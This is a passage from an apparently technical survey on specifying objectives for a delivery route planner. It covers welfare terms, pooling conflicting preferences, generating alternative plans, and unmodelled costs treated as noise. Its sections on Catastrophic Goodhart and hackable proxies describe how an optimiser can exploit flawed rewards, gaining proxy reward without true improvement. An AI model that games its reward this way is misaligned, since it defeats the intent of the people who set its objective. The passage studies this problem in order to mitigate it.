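Returning the key loses the first agent one point and saves the second 90, so even a tiny weight on the second agent's points makes returning it worthwhile. Designers don't need to know the exact weight when an agent sacrifices so little to avoid a harm. They have less room for error with the delivery planner, because too high a weight on disturbance would make it choose C.

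A welfare term protects only the people it includes. In another example by Alamdari and colleagues, three agents head for an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through. With a weight of 1 on the owner, the system walks around the garden. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces another agent to take the long way too. Similarly, in work by Sun and colleagues, a very courteous car reversed and blocked the car behind it so that an oncoming driver could pass undisturbed, because its objective gave no weight to the driver behind.

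Designers also have to choose how to combine people's welfare. Besides the average, Alamdari and colleagues consider the worst case and a version that counts only losses. When their agent had a doll to leave for others to play with, it put the doll near most of them if it used the average. If it used the worst case, it placed the doll to reduce the longest distance anyone had to walk. If it counted only losses, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have made one agent worse off. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) adds the possibility of a vote within each group.

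The main practical difficulty is finding out other people's value functions. Alamdari and colleagues assume a distribution over these functions is available, and note that different people's rewards may be on very different scales. Sun and colleagues likewise give the car the other driver's cost function. A delivery company has no such function for residents, so it would have to ask them.

### Pooling people who disagree

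Suppose 60 customers each lose four minutes if the van takes route B instead of route A, and 40 residents each lose seven minutes of sleep if it takes A. B is better overall, because the customers lose 240 minutes in total under B, while the residents lose 280 under A. But if the company asks all 100 people which route they prefer, and each answers in their own interest, 60 choose A.

A Bradley-Terry model with a slope of 1, fitted to these answers, puts A ahead by log(60/40), or about 0.4 minutes, but averaged over the 100 people, B is ahead by 0.4 minutes. The fitted model also doesn't show the conflict, since a single dispatcher who found the routes almost equally good would choose A just as often. The pooled answers would be the same if each resident lost 70 minutes instead of seven.

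*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that this is a general problem. It uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as which group a person belongs to. If people compare every pair of options equally often, the learned reward ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average probability of being preferred to another option. This count depends on how many people prefer an option, but not on how much it matters to them. In the paper's example, a college admissions chatbot asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users are well off and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps those users slightly but badly hurts the students who need it.

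Borda counts also give people a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose all three routes are available, and customers rank them A, B, C while residents rank them C, B, A. The Borda counts are 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.4 for C, so A wins. If residents instead report the ranking B, C, A, B's count rises to 0.7 and B wins, a result residents prefer to A. In this case the lie gives the best overall result, but a company can't rely on that.

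Recent experiments suggest that conflicts of this kind are common and easy to miss. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), two pools of annotators judged the same language model answers and had opposite preferences on 29.8% of the items, yet both pools produced the same ranking of six models. The rankings agreed partly because there were so few models. With ten, the same amount of disagreement changed the ranking with probability 0.86. *PrefMoE* (2026) increased the number of annotators on simulated control tasks from 10 to 100 while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Methods that learned a single reward got worse, including one designed to filter out wrong labels. Such filtering is of limited use when annotators disagree because they want different things. A model that combined several specialised reward networks was almost unaffected.

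Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single score. They tested this on chatbot data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the method detected the conflict without being told which quality each rater had judged. The company could tell from a wide spread in route A's scores that something is wrong, but not who objects or how to settle the matter.

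*Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) trains a separate reward model for each group, then applies an explicit rule to find a compromise. Choosing the rule is still a value judgement, but separate models make it visible. In the delivery example, a majority vote picks A, while adding up the minutes and minimising the largest loss to any one person both pick B. With 70 customers and 30 residents, adding up the minutes would switch to A, but minimising the largest loss would still pick B.

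These methods also have practical limits. Adding up losses requires people to answer in a common unit such as minutes, not just say which route they prefer. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) notes that such methods typically rely on stable, coherent groups. For example, a resident who orders a parcel belongs to both groups and may answer differently on the day it arrives.

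How to treat the minority also depends on why the company asked. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes annotators who stand in for the designers, annotators who provide evidence about some fact, and annotators who have authority to speak for a population. The company may reasonably treat a few dissenting answers as mistakes if it asked whether a van is louder than a set limit. But when residents are speaking for themselves, treating dissenting answers as mistakes again leaves out the objective of the residents who gave them.

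### Offering a choice of plans

A company can also leave residents' objectives out of the model and let people choose among several good plans. Brill argued for this in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (1979). When a model omits something important, the best plan may be one the model rates as inferior. Route B, for example, is worse than A if the model counts only driving time, and a search for the best trade-offs between driving time and fuel might also discard it.

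Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982) developed the idea into a method, often called MGA, in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives* and illustrated it with a land-use planning problem. They observed that many plans can be almost equally good on the modelled issues but differ greatly in what they involve, and that some may be much better on the issues the model leaves out. Chang, Brill and Hopkins tested several ways of finding such "good and different" plans for a wastewater treatment system.

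The method starts by finding the least-cost plan. The modeller then sets a budget somewhat above that cost and searches within it for plans that differ from the ones already found. Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling to Generate Continuous Alternatives*, write the second search as

minimise w · x, subject to cost(x) ≤ (1 + ε) × least cost

Here x lists the decisions in the plan, such as how much wind power to build, and ε is the extra cost allowed. The plan must still meet all the original requirements. The weights w change from one run to the next, for example to penalise whatever earlier plans relied on, so that the next plan tends to avoid it.

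The delivery planner's fastest route takes 30 minutes, so a 15% budget allows routes of up to 34.5 minutes, which includes A and B but not C. The first search finds A, and searching again with a penalty on A's streets finds B. People who know about the disturbance can now choose B, even though nobody has quantified that disturbance. The slack method described earlier also sets a budget above the minimum, but it needs a learned penalty to choose a plan within it.

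Lau and colleagues argue that with MGA, researchers don't have to assume what stakeholders want. They also describe a faster way to explore the results when decisions can vary continuously, as they can in many energy models. Any weighted average of feasible plans is then also feasible and within budget, so a computer can produce new plans in seconds. In their example, an environmental group looks for the plan that uses the least farmland while a climate group limits new gas plants, and the two groups then combine their demands to see what is still possible. Listing only the range of each quantity could mislead both groups, because achieving the best value of one may rule out the best value of another.

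### What people chose in Longyearbyen

Researchers have generated many sets of alternatives but seldom shown them to the people affected. One exception is Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders*. In March 2024 they asked 126 residents of Longyearbyen, about 5% of the Arctic settlement's population, to design its future energy system. They recruited people in a grocery store, a university centre, a library and two cafés, and avoided tourists.

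Each person used five sliders to set investment in wind, solar power, imported green fuels, heat storage and hydrogen. The sliders allowed only designs that met the town's energy needs and cost at most 125% more than the cheapest. As people moved them, the screen showed the effects on total cost, electricity and heat prices, emissions, vulnerability, visual impact and land use. The researchers had calculated 56,050 designs in advance and estimated the effects of designs between them.

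Most participants chose to invest considerably in solar power and hydrogen, although neither was competitive in the cheapest design. Their typical spending on wind and imported fuels was close to that in the cheapest design. When asked about their priorities, 69% named emissions, 49% vulnerability and 47% the price of electricity.

The median design cost 91% more than the cheapest. But when the researchers asked directly how much extra cost was acceptable, the median answer was 15%. Vågerö and colleagues suggest that the total cost may have been hard to grasp in a session of 5 to 20 minutes. Some residents may also have expected the Norwegian government, which heavily subsidises the town, to pay. The 91% figure therefore suggests that people cared about more than cost, but it may not reflect how much extra they would pay.

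*Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs* (Lombardi and Pfenninger, 2024) uses people's favourite plans to guide a second search. The method looks for features that distinguish the favourites, such as unusually little onshore wind, and generates more plans with those features. In a test on a model of Portugal's energy system with a 10% budget, the share of plans that scored close to the best compromise rose from about 1% in the first search to 18% in the second.

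No stakeholders took part in this test. Lombardi and Pfenninger assumed five preferences that interviews in Portugal suggested were plausible, and measured compromise by weighting all five equally. The result shows that the search can find more plans of a desired kind, but the test did not examine whether real people would agree on one.

Norwegian researchers used a different method with school students. They held workshops and gave the students a questionnaire about the energy system (*Beyond costs*, 2025). They then turned the answers into coefficients in an energy model and discussed the resulting designs with the students (*Engaging young people for a more inclusive national energy transition*, 2025). This puts people's preferences into the objective, so the researchers have to decide how to convert each answer into a number. In Longyearbyen, residents could weigh the effects themselves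 without having to explain how.

### Who chooses, and how often

Offering alternatives does not help people who have no part in choosing between them. If only the dispatcher sees routes A and B, and the dispatcher's bonus depends on driving time, the company will still use A. The Longyearbyen participants matched the town fairly well in age and sex, but accommodation and food service workers made up 7% of the sample and 17% of the town. The population also changes quickly, so many of the people who will live with the new energy system probably did not live there during the study.

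Whoever draws up the options also has a lot of influence. Some Longyearbyen residents wanted to return to coal, build nuclear power or reduce consumption, but the sliders offered none of these. The researchers had excluded coal because of Norway's climate targets and nuclear power because even small reactors would be too large for the town. Residents didn't get to weigh these reasons, though they may be good ones. The vulnerability score also depended on the researchers' judgement, with half of its weight on imported energy.

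The budget matters just as much. A 10% budget would leave the delivery company with only route A, while a 35% budget would include C. In Longyearbyen, the median budget people said they would accept was 15%, which would have ruled out more than half of the designs they chose. A company that sets the budget privately can therefore avoid an unwelcome choice without refusing a request. It would be fairer to agree on the budget with residents first, or at least to show them what a larger one would add.

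This approach suits a one-off plan, such as a new power system, because the decision lasts for years and justifies the time people spend on it. But a delivery company might plan a thousand routes a day. At five minutes per route, even one person would need 83 hours to judge a day's routes. A welfare term or a learned residual can handle that volume because people don't have to judge every decision.

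The company could still set its general policy by offering a choice between alternatives, and then learn from what is chosen. If residents and customers together choose B over A, then A's extra disturbance is worth at least four minutes, a lower limit like the one the driver's choices gave earlier. If they also choose B over C, which takes six minutes longer, then B's extra disturbance over C is worth at most six minutes. The planner can apply these limits to similar streets every day, and the company can repeat the exercise when its routes or the neighbourhood change.

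## Whether unmodelled effects can be treated as noise

Unmodelled effects are *noise* if they amount to an error with mean zero that is independent of the decision, given what is modelled. A company that leaves disturbance out of its planner's objective might treat it as noise and argue that the omission doesn't matter, since a van bothers more people than usual on some days and fewer on others, and the effects should average out over a year.

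An error in the *feedback* makes an answer or measurement differ from what the person wants, as when a tired dispatcher picks the wrong route. An error in the *objective* makes the planner ignore a real cost or benefit. Collecting more answers averages out the dispatcher's random mistakes, but it doesn't add a missing cost to the objective.

### The case from economics

Economists have treated what they cannot observe as random for decades, with good results. In a *random utility model*, the utility that person n gets from option j is

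U(n, j) = V(n, j) + ε(n, j)

where V depends on attributes that the researcher observes, such as fare and travel time, and ε covers everything else. The course slides *Logit Model* explain that researchers model ε as random because they do not observe it. The people themselves do know their own ε, and they choose the option with the highest total.

If the errors ε are independent across options and follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the chance of choosing option j is exp(V(j)) divided by the sum of exp(V) over all options. This is the logit model, which Train (2010), in *Logit*, calls by far the easiest and most widely used model of such choices. With two options it is the Bradley-Terry model. The formula is the same whether ε reflects a mistake or a good reason the researcher did not know about, so a dispatcher who makes a mistake and one who has heard complaints can produce identical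 data.

Random utility models have predicted well in at least one hard test. The economist Daniel McFadden recalls in Access Magazine that he set out to forecast demand for BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, before it opened. According to another article in Access Magazine (2016), his forecasts were right. BART's own initial forecast of 258,500 riders in 1975 was about double the actual number, 131,400. The article says that few later forecasts for other cities were nearly as accurate as McFadden's, although his models were available to everyone.

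The noise assumption suits this task for two reasons. The forecast is a total over many people, so individual quirks largely cancel. Travellers also decide for themselves whether to take the train, so someone who hates tunnels will avoid it even if the model has no term for tunnels. The delivery planner, however, acts on its own model, so a cost missing from the model doesn't affect its decisions.

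The planner can treat unmodelled effects as noise only if they average zero for every route, are unrelated to its choice of route, are unrelated across routes, and are rarely extreme. Economists can often make the average zero by estimating a separate constant for each option. For the planner, such a constant would be the simplest kind of learned residual.

Wise and Hausman (1978) considered it quite unrealistic in many situations to assume that errors are unrelated across options. Suppose a dispatcher uses routes A and B equally often, and the city opens a lane that differs from B by one street. The logit model, which makes this assumption, predicts that each route will get a third of the trips. If the dispatcher sees the lane and B as practically the same, A will keep half the trips and the other two will get a quarter each. Wise and Hausman proposed a model that allows correlated errors.

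Correlated errors are a problem for forecasting but can help a planner. If the experts underestimate B and the new lane by the same amount, the error does not affect the choice between them.

### Effects that are the same for every action

Suppose heavy rain adds 15 minutes to every route. The true totals become 54 for A, 51 for B and 55 for C, and B is still the best. An unmodelled effect that does not depend on the action leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, however large or irregular the effect is.

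*Action Centered Contextual Bandits* (Greenewald, Tewari and colleagues, 2017) bases a learning method on this fact. The method is for *contextual bandits*, decision problems in which the learner observes the situation, takes an action and sees only that action's reward, and in which actions don't influence later situations. It splits the reward into a baseline, which is the reward for doing nothing, and the change that an action makes, and it models only the change. The baseline can be arbitrarily complicated and can shift abruptly, because the best action does not depend on it.

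The baseline can still do harm through the feedback. If the planner mostly drives B on Mondays, and traffic is bad everywhere on Mondays, B will look worse than it is. The remedy is to randomise. Let π be the known probability of driving B instead of A, let I be 1 if the van drives B and 0 if it drives A, and let r be the observed reward. Then

E[ (I − π) r ] = π(1 − π)(r_B − r_A)

and dividing by π(1 − π) gives an unbiased estimate of B's lead.

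For example, suppose a snowstorm adds 100 minutes to both routes, so the rewards are −136 for B and −139 for A, and the planner tosses a coin to choose between them. The estimate of B's lead is −272 minutes if the van drives B and 278 if it drives A. Both estimates are far off, but they average 3 minutes, which is B's true lead. The method works without a model of snow, though it needs many days of data.

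Greenewald and colleagues tested the method on data from HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests short walks up to five times a day. How much people walk without a suggestion depends on many things the app can't observe. Using 33,797 previously recorded decision points rather than a new trial, they estimated that their method would raise step counts by 3.9% over sending suggestions at a fixed rate, compared with 1.6% for a standard bandit algorithm.

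*Semiparametric Contextual Bandits* (Krishnamurthy, Wu and Syrgkanis, 2018) strengthened the theory. It lets an adversary who knows the history choose the baseline in each round. Its algorithm's regret still grows no faster than d√T, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of features and T the number of rounds. This matches the best known bounds for problems without a changing baseline.

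They also proved that randomising is necessary. For any deterministic algorithm, there is a two-action problem in which its regret is at least T/2. The difficulty comes entirely from the limited feedback, because an algorithm that saw both rewards in each round could subtract one from the other to remove the baseline. Randomising has a small drawback, since their algorithm did slightly worse than standard ones in simulations without a changing baseline.

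In a longer decision problem, "the same for every action" has to include later consequences. The residents' patience on a given morning is the same whichever route the van takes, but driving route A uses up more of it. An effect that depends only on the state can therefore still favour one action over another, a case the bandit results do not cover.

### Random errors and steady ones

Now suppose the unmodelled effect does depend on the route. If it varies from trip to trip with mean zero and a standard deviation of 3 minutes, its total over 10,000 independent trips has a standard deviation of 3 × √10,000 = 300 minutes, or 0.03 minutes per trip. A steady error of one minute per trip adds up to 10,000 minutes. The total steady error equals the standard deviation of the random total after nine trips and exceeds it from then on.

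Regret bounds for *misspecified linear bandits* have the same two parts. In these problems, the learner treats each action's reward as a weighted sum of d known features, but this is wrong by up to ε. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, give an algorithm whose regret after n rounds with k actions is, up to a constant, at most

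√( d n log(nk) ) + ε n √d log n

The first term comes from noise in the feedback. It shrinks towards zero when divided by the number of rounds, n, so the learner eventually recovers from noisy answers. The second term comes from the error in the objective and grows at least in proportion to n. A better algorithm can't remove it. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) reviews this research and notes a lower bound showing that some regret proportional to εn is unavoidable.

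The factor √d means that small errors in the model can become larger errors in the decision. Suppose eight features describe each route's cost to within half a minute, and measurements are exact. Lattimore and colleagues' result guarantees that testing at most 40 well-chosen routes is enough to find one within just over five minutes of the best, even if there are millions of routes. When there are many features, finding a route within close to half a minute of the best requires, in the worst case, testing almost all of them.

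Lattimore and colleagues point out that this √d factor does not multiply ε in prediction, where a model fitted to n random examples has an average squared error of about d/n + ε² on further examples of the same kind. That average describes how well a forecaster does on typical cases, but a planner is judged on the one route it picks, which may be the route where the model is most wrong. McFadden's success with BART is therefore weak evidence that a planner can ignore the same kind of error.

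A linear model that is wrong about only one option can cause regret proportional to T. Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *Misspecified Linear Bandits*, proved this for any algorithm that has the best possible guarantee when the model is right. They start from a problem with about √T options in which the model is right. Such an algorithm spends so few rounds on bad options that it tries at least one of them only a few times. They then raise that option's reward until the option is the best. The algorithm still rarely tries it, so it loses reward in nearly every round.

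Their remedy is to test the linear model on a sample of options before relying on it, and to switch to an algorithm that ignores the features if the test fails. This works when the model is wrong about most options. If it is wrong about only one option in a thousand, the sample will probably miss that option.

Whether an error matters also depends on how much the options differ in cost. If the written cost of each route is off by at most ε, the route with the lowest written cost is the best one whenever it beats every other by more than 2ε. For a learner that has to estimate the d weights, *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) finds an error threshold of about Δ/√d, where Δ is the smallest gap between the best option and any other. When there are more options than rounds, regret stays constant if the error is below the threshold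 and grows linearly if it is above.

### The optimiser's curse

So far the errors have belonged to the routes. Choosing among routes creates a further problem, even if every error has mean zero.

Suppose 100 routes all have a true cost of 36 minutes, and the experts' estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 3 minutes. The lowest of the 100 estimates will be about 28.5 minutes on average. The planner picks that route and the van takes 36 minutes, on average about 7.5 more than estimated. Although the estimate for any given route is unbiased, the estimate for the chosen route is biased low because the planner picks the lowest one.

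Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their example of three options whose true values are all zero. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the average disappointment as about 0.85 standard deviations with three options and about 2 with thirty. For the delivery company, these would be 2.5 and 6 minutes. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced some of the original figures but kept the finding that disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

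If all 100 routes are equally good, the company only gets a wrong forecast. The curse leads to wrong decisions when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose routes in the town average 38 minutes with a standard deviation of 3. The estimate for B is 36 with an error of about 1 minute, and the estimate for a new route is 33 with an error of about 6. Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian, and moves each estimate towards the average:

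adjusted estimate = average + (spread² / (spread² + error²)) × (estimate − average)

This gives 38 + 0.9 × (−2) = 36.2 for B and 38 + 0.2 × (−5) = 37 for the new route, so the planner should stay with B. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, discusses hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the average and spread from the options themselves. If all the errors are equally large, the adjustment corrects the forecast without changing the ranking.

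The curse also depends on whether a route's unmodelled cost is related to its written cost. If the two were unrelated, choosing the lowest written cost would cause no disappointment on average, because the chosen route would have an average unmodelled cost. The company would still miss chances to do better. In the delivery table, however, the written and unmodelled costs have a correlation of −0.91. Three routes are too few to generalise from, but the cause of this correlation is common. A short cut through residential streets is fast and disturbing for the same reason, so choosing routes for low driving time also selects for high disturbance.

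### When extreme errors are too common

Designers often try to limit the damage from a flawed reward by penalizing the KL divergence between the new policy and an old one. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can fail if the error in the reward has heavy tails.

They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X the error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. Their first theorem says that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, any target average and any KL limit above zero, there is another distribution that reaches the target while its KL divergence from the original stays within the limit.

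The proof constructs that distribution. Pick a high threshold t and raise the total probability of values above t to c/t. Those values are all larger than t, so they add at least about t × c/t = c to the average. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) × log( (c/t) / P(X > t) )

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the expression goes to zero as the threshold rises. The table gives approximate divergences for c = 10.

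| Chance of exceeding t | Divergence at t = 1,000 | Divergence at t = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t³ (heavy tail) | 0.15 | 0.002 |
| e^(−t) (light tail) | 10 | 10 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 (light tail) | 5,000 | 500,000 |

In the first row, a policy can behave normally 99.99% of the time and still gain at least 10 points on average. A delivery planner could do this if its learned residual occasionally gave a route a score that was far too good. The planner would choose sensible routes almost every day, but on the rare occasions when it took such a route, it would get a huge proxy reward without improving the true reward.

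The result is much better if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, V. Kwa and colleagues prove that if V also has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can make the true reward as high as we like. They prove similar results for a system that picks at random among actions whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, so the problem is not confined to KL penalties.

It matters here that the error is independent of V, and a mean of zero does not guarantee this. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, V follows a standard normal distribution. The error has a variance of 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise, so it averages zero at every value of V. Yet very high proxy rewards come almost entirely from large errors when V is in that range. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of V as 0. It should be 1, because within the range a higher V makes a very high total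 more likely. With either limit, V stops improving however hard the system optimises.

They also looked for heavy tails in two language reward models. The scores of 16,000 chatbot responses looked roughly normally distributed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text did not find an easy exploit. Using the best text 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. These results are reassuring about those two models, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

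Light tails alone can't explain why over-optimisation occurs in practice. Earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising too far against small reward models lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in those reward models depend on true quality, which would break the independence assumption. Their theorem also shows only that bad policies with low divergence exist, not that training will find them.

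A simple precaution is to cap the reward, as with the learned residuals described earlier, because a bounded error can't have a heavy tail. But some real costs are extreme. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an automated stock trader, which would have no incentive to avoid huge losses if its rewards were clipped. Similarly, a one-minute cap on the residual would limit the effect of absurd scores on the delivery planner, but it would also count a fatal accident as one minute.

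### Proxies that fit only the old behaviour

A written cost may also look right because the experts compared it with how people used to drive. *Correlated Proxies* measures this agreement as the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward across states and actions, weighted by how often a base policy visits them. A reward counts as a proxy only if r is positive, and the proxy is *hackable* if optimising it gives a lower true reward than the base policy does.

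Suppose the company's vans used to drive the three routes equally often. Over those trips, the written cost and the true cost have a correlation of 0.35, so the written cost qualifies as a proxy. Optimising the written cost means taking route A every day, which raises the average true cost from 38.3 minutes to 39, so the proxy is hackable.

The main theorem limits how bad the new policy can be:

(gain in true reward) / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [ (gain in proxy reward) / σ_proxy − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) ]

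Both gains are relative to the base policy, and each σ is a standard deviation under that policy. The χ² divergence measures how much the shares of time differ between the two policies. It is the average, under the new policy, of (new share / old share) − 1. Driving A every day triples A's share, so χ² is 2. The right-hand side is then about −0.54, so the theorem doesn't rule out a loss. The actual value is −0.39.

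*Correlated Proxies* therefore recommends maximising the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy √(1 − r²). For the delivery planner, λ is about 3.85, and the best policy under this objective drives A on 64% of days, B on 36% and C never. Its average true cost is 37.9 minutes, which is lower than that of the old policy or of driving A every day, but higher than that of driving B every day. The penalty limits the damage from the missing cost by keeping the policy close to past behaviour, but it doesn't identify what is missing.

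The penalty applies to both the system's choices in each situation and the situations it ends up in. In the glucose-control task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time takes nearly the same actions as the base policy, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. The table gives the median true reward in five tasks, where higher is better. In each column, each penalty uses the strength that gave the best true reward.

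| Task | No penalty | Base policy | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −29.6 | −12.3 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato gridworld | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

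The χ² penalty beat both the base policy and the usual KL penalty in every task. But in the pandemic task, its gain over the base policy was small compared with the gain from training on the true reward. In the chatbot task, the result was close, and the two kinds of penalty differ only in their formula because a single response has no later states. The strength of each penalty was also chosen using the true reward, which a designer would not have, so the results overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice. The company could estimate r by asking people to score a sample of past trips.

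A χ² penalty also helps against heavy tails, because the average error can rise by at most √χ² times the error's standard deviation under the base policy. At t = 1,000, the trick in the first row of the heavy-tail table produces a KL divergence of only 0.15 but a χ² of about 100,000. The bound requires a finite standard deviation, which the most extreme heavy-tailed distributions do not have.

### Telling noise from a missing feature

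When a person's correction doesn't fit the model, the system can treat it as a mistake or as evidence that the model lacks something. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) distinguish these cases in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* with a test that builds on their group's earlier work on misspecified models. They assume that the probability of a correction is proportional to exp(β R), where R is the total reward of the corrected movement and β is the reliability coefficient introduced earlier. Most methods fix β in advance, but they estimate it together with the reward weights and interpret it as the robot's confidence that its features can explain the correction. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the robot concludes that a feature is missing.

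Suppose the delivery planner's model contains only driving time, and a dispatcher changes route A to route B. Driving time can't explain this choice, because A is faster. With the best-fitting β, about 0.04, B has a probability of 34%, barely more than the 33% it would have if the dispatcher picked among the three routes at random.

A low β from one correction could mean that the model is missing a cost or that the dispatcher clicked on the wrong route. Repeated corrections help to distinguish the two, because slips should scatter across the routes, while a missing cost should shift choices in the same direction each time. If the dispatcher chooses B on twenty days in a row, the driving-time model gives that sequence a probability of less than one in a billion. Adding disturbance with its true weight raises the probability to about 27%. The twenty choices still don't show that the missing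 feature is disturbance, because a habit of choosing B could produce the same sequence.

Bobu and colleagues therefore have the robot ask the person for data about the missing feature. In their example, a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a laptop and a person pushes it away. The robot then requests *feature traces*, in which the person moves the arm from a place where the missing feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to a place where it is weak. Each point on a trace should have a higher feature value than every later point, so a trace of 39 points gives 741 ordered pairs. The algorithm fits a small neural network to the pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula, adds the network's output to the list of features with an initial weight of zero, and uses the original correction to update the weight.

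They tested this on a physical arm in three tasks, each with one feature missing. They compared it with learning a reward from full demonstrations, using a neural network that was also given the known features. With up to ten traces or demonstrations, learning from traces always produced rewards closer to the true one. Learning from demonstrations did not reliably improve with more of them, and its results varied a lot depending on which ones it received.

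In a user study, twelve people taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each. Their features were less accurate than the ones the researchers taught but far better than random ones. Rewards built on the participants' features were more accurate than rewards learned from expert demonstrations on the physical arm, although the researchers supplied the corrections that set the weights.

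These results are better evidence about teaching a feature than about discovering one. The researchers told participants, nearly all of whom had a technical background, which feature to teach. Bobu and colleagues also warn that people may not know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort. Disturbance seems easier, because a resident could rank places by disturbance, from the street below the bedrooms to the edge of an industrial estate, and that ranking would contain most of what the planner needs.

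### The risk of modelling everything

Modelling everything that might matter would avoid the risk of leaving things out, but the usual objection is *overfitting*, where a model has so many adjustable parts that it learns the accidents of its data. Greenewald and colleagues argue that, in health apps, a model flexible enough to capture all of a person's behaviour would need far more data than the few hundred decision points a study typically collects. The demonstration-based reward in Bobu and colleagues' experiments seems to have failed because of overfitting.

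The objection is right about flexible models, but it doesn't show that the omitted effects are noise. Steinhardt distinguishes overfitting, which comes from having too little data, from misspecification, which can persist however much data there is. A company has good reason to keep its model small when it has twenty comparisons, but less reason when it has twenty thousand.

A designer can also reduce the data needed by modelling selectively. Only differences between actions affect the choice, so the model can leave out whatever the actions share. In the HeartSteps data, four features described the effect of a suggestion and seven described the baseline. The regret bound for Greenewald and colleagues' method includes a factor of 4² = 16, compared with 11² = 121 for a standard method that models both parts. Bobu and colleagues follow the same principle when they ask for one feature after repeated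 corrections suggest that one is missing.

### A rule for leaving an effect out

The planner can safely treat an unmodelled effect as noise if the expected difference it makes between the available actions, including later consequences, is zero or too small to change which action the model ranks first. Random variation around that expected difference doesn't change the best choice as long as the company cares about total cost. The planner's choice of routes must also not depend on the errors, as it does in the optimiser's curse.

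| Unmodelled effect | Expected difference between A and B | Safe to leave out? |
|---|---|---|
| Rain that slows every route equally | 0 | Yes, but randomise when learning from it |
| Lucky and unlucky traffic lights | 0 | Yes |
| Engine wear | 0.5 minutes | Yes, while the written gap is 4 minutes |
| Disturbance to residents | 7 minutes | No |

Whether an unmodelled effect can be treated as noise can depend on the options being compared. Omitting engine wear worth half a minute is harmless with these three routes, but it could change the choice between two new routes whose written costs are 20 seconds apart. A planner that searches thousands of routes will find many pairs that close, so the same omission becomes riskier as the number of routes grows.

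The company can check an effect by assigning two routes at random and measuring it on each. If the effect varies by 3 minutes from day to day, about 72 days on each route are enough to detect a steady one-minute difference at two standard errors. Asking more people about the same few days would reduce the error in the feedback, but it wouldn't make up for having too few days.

Such a trial can't measure the expected cost of rare disasters. Suppose a fatal crash counts as 100,000 minutes and has a chance of 1 in 20,000 per trip on route A and 1 in 100,000 on B. The expected costs are then 5 minutes and 1 minute, and the 4-minute difference is enough to cancel A's whole lead on the written cost. Yet 72 trips on A would pass without a crash more than 99% of the time, and crashes would appear to make no difference. For such effects, the company should take the probabilities from accident records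 covering many more vans and write the expected cost into the specified part.

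## When adding the two parts is wrong

The planner adds the company's written cost and the learned residual. With an unrestricted residual, this sum can represent any objective. Problems arise when a designer restricts the residual, which designers nearly always do because a residual that can depend on everything is as hard to learn as the whole objective.

The residual may have fewer inputs than the true objective, for example the hour of a delivery but not the van's speed. People may judge the missing part on its own, as when residents score noise without seeing driving times. Or the company may learn the residual once and keep it after the experts change the written cost. Each restriction assumes that the missing part doesn't depend on what was left out, whether that is the van's speed, driving times or changes to the written cost, and the assumption can be false.

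### When a ranking can be a sum

Economists have worked out when a sum can represent preferences. The main condition is *preferential independence*. A group of attributes is preferentially independent of the others if the values of the others don't affect how people rank options that differ only in that group. Under this condition, if the company would accept two extra minutes of driving to save a litre of fuel on a quiet street, it must accept the same trade on a noisy one.

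*Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 1960) proves that we can give each attribute its own score and rank options by the total if at least three attributes matter, every group of them is preferentially independent of the rest, and preferences are complete, consistent and continuous.

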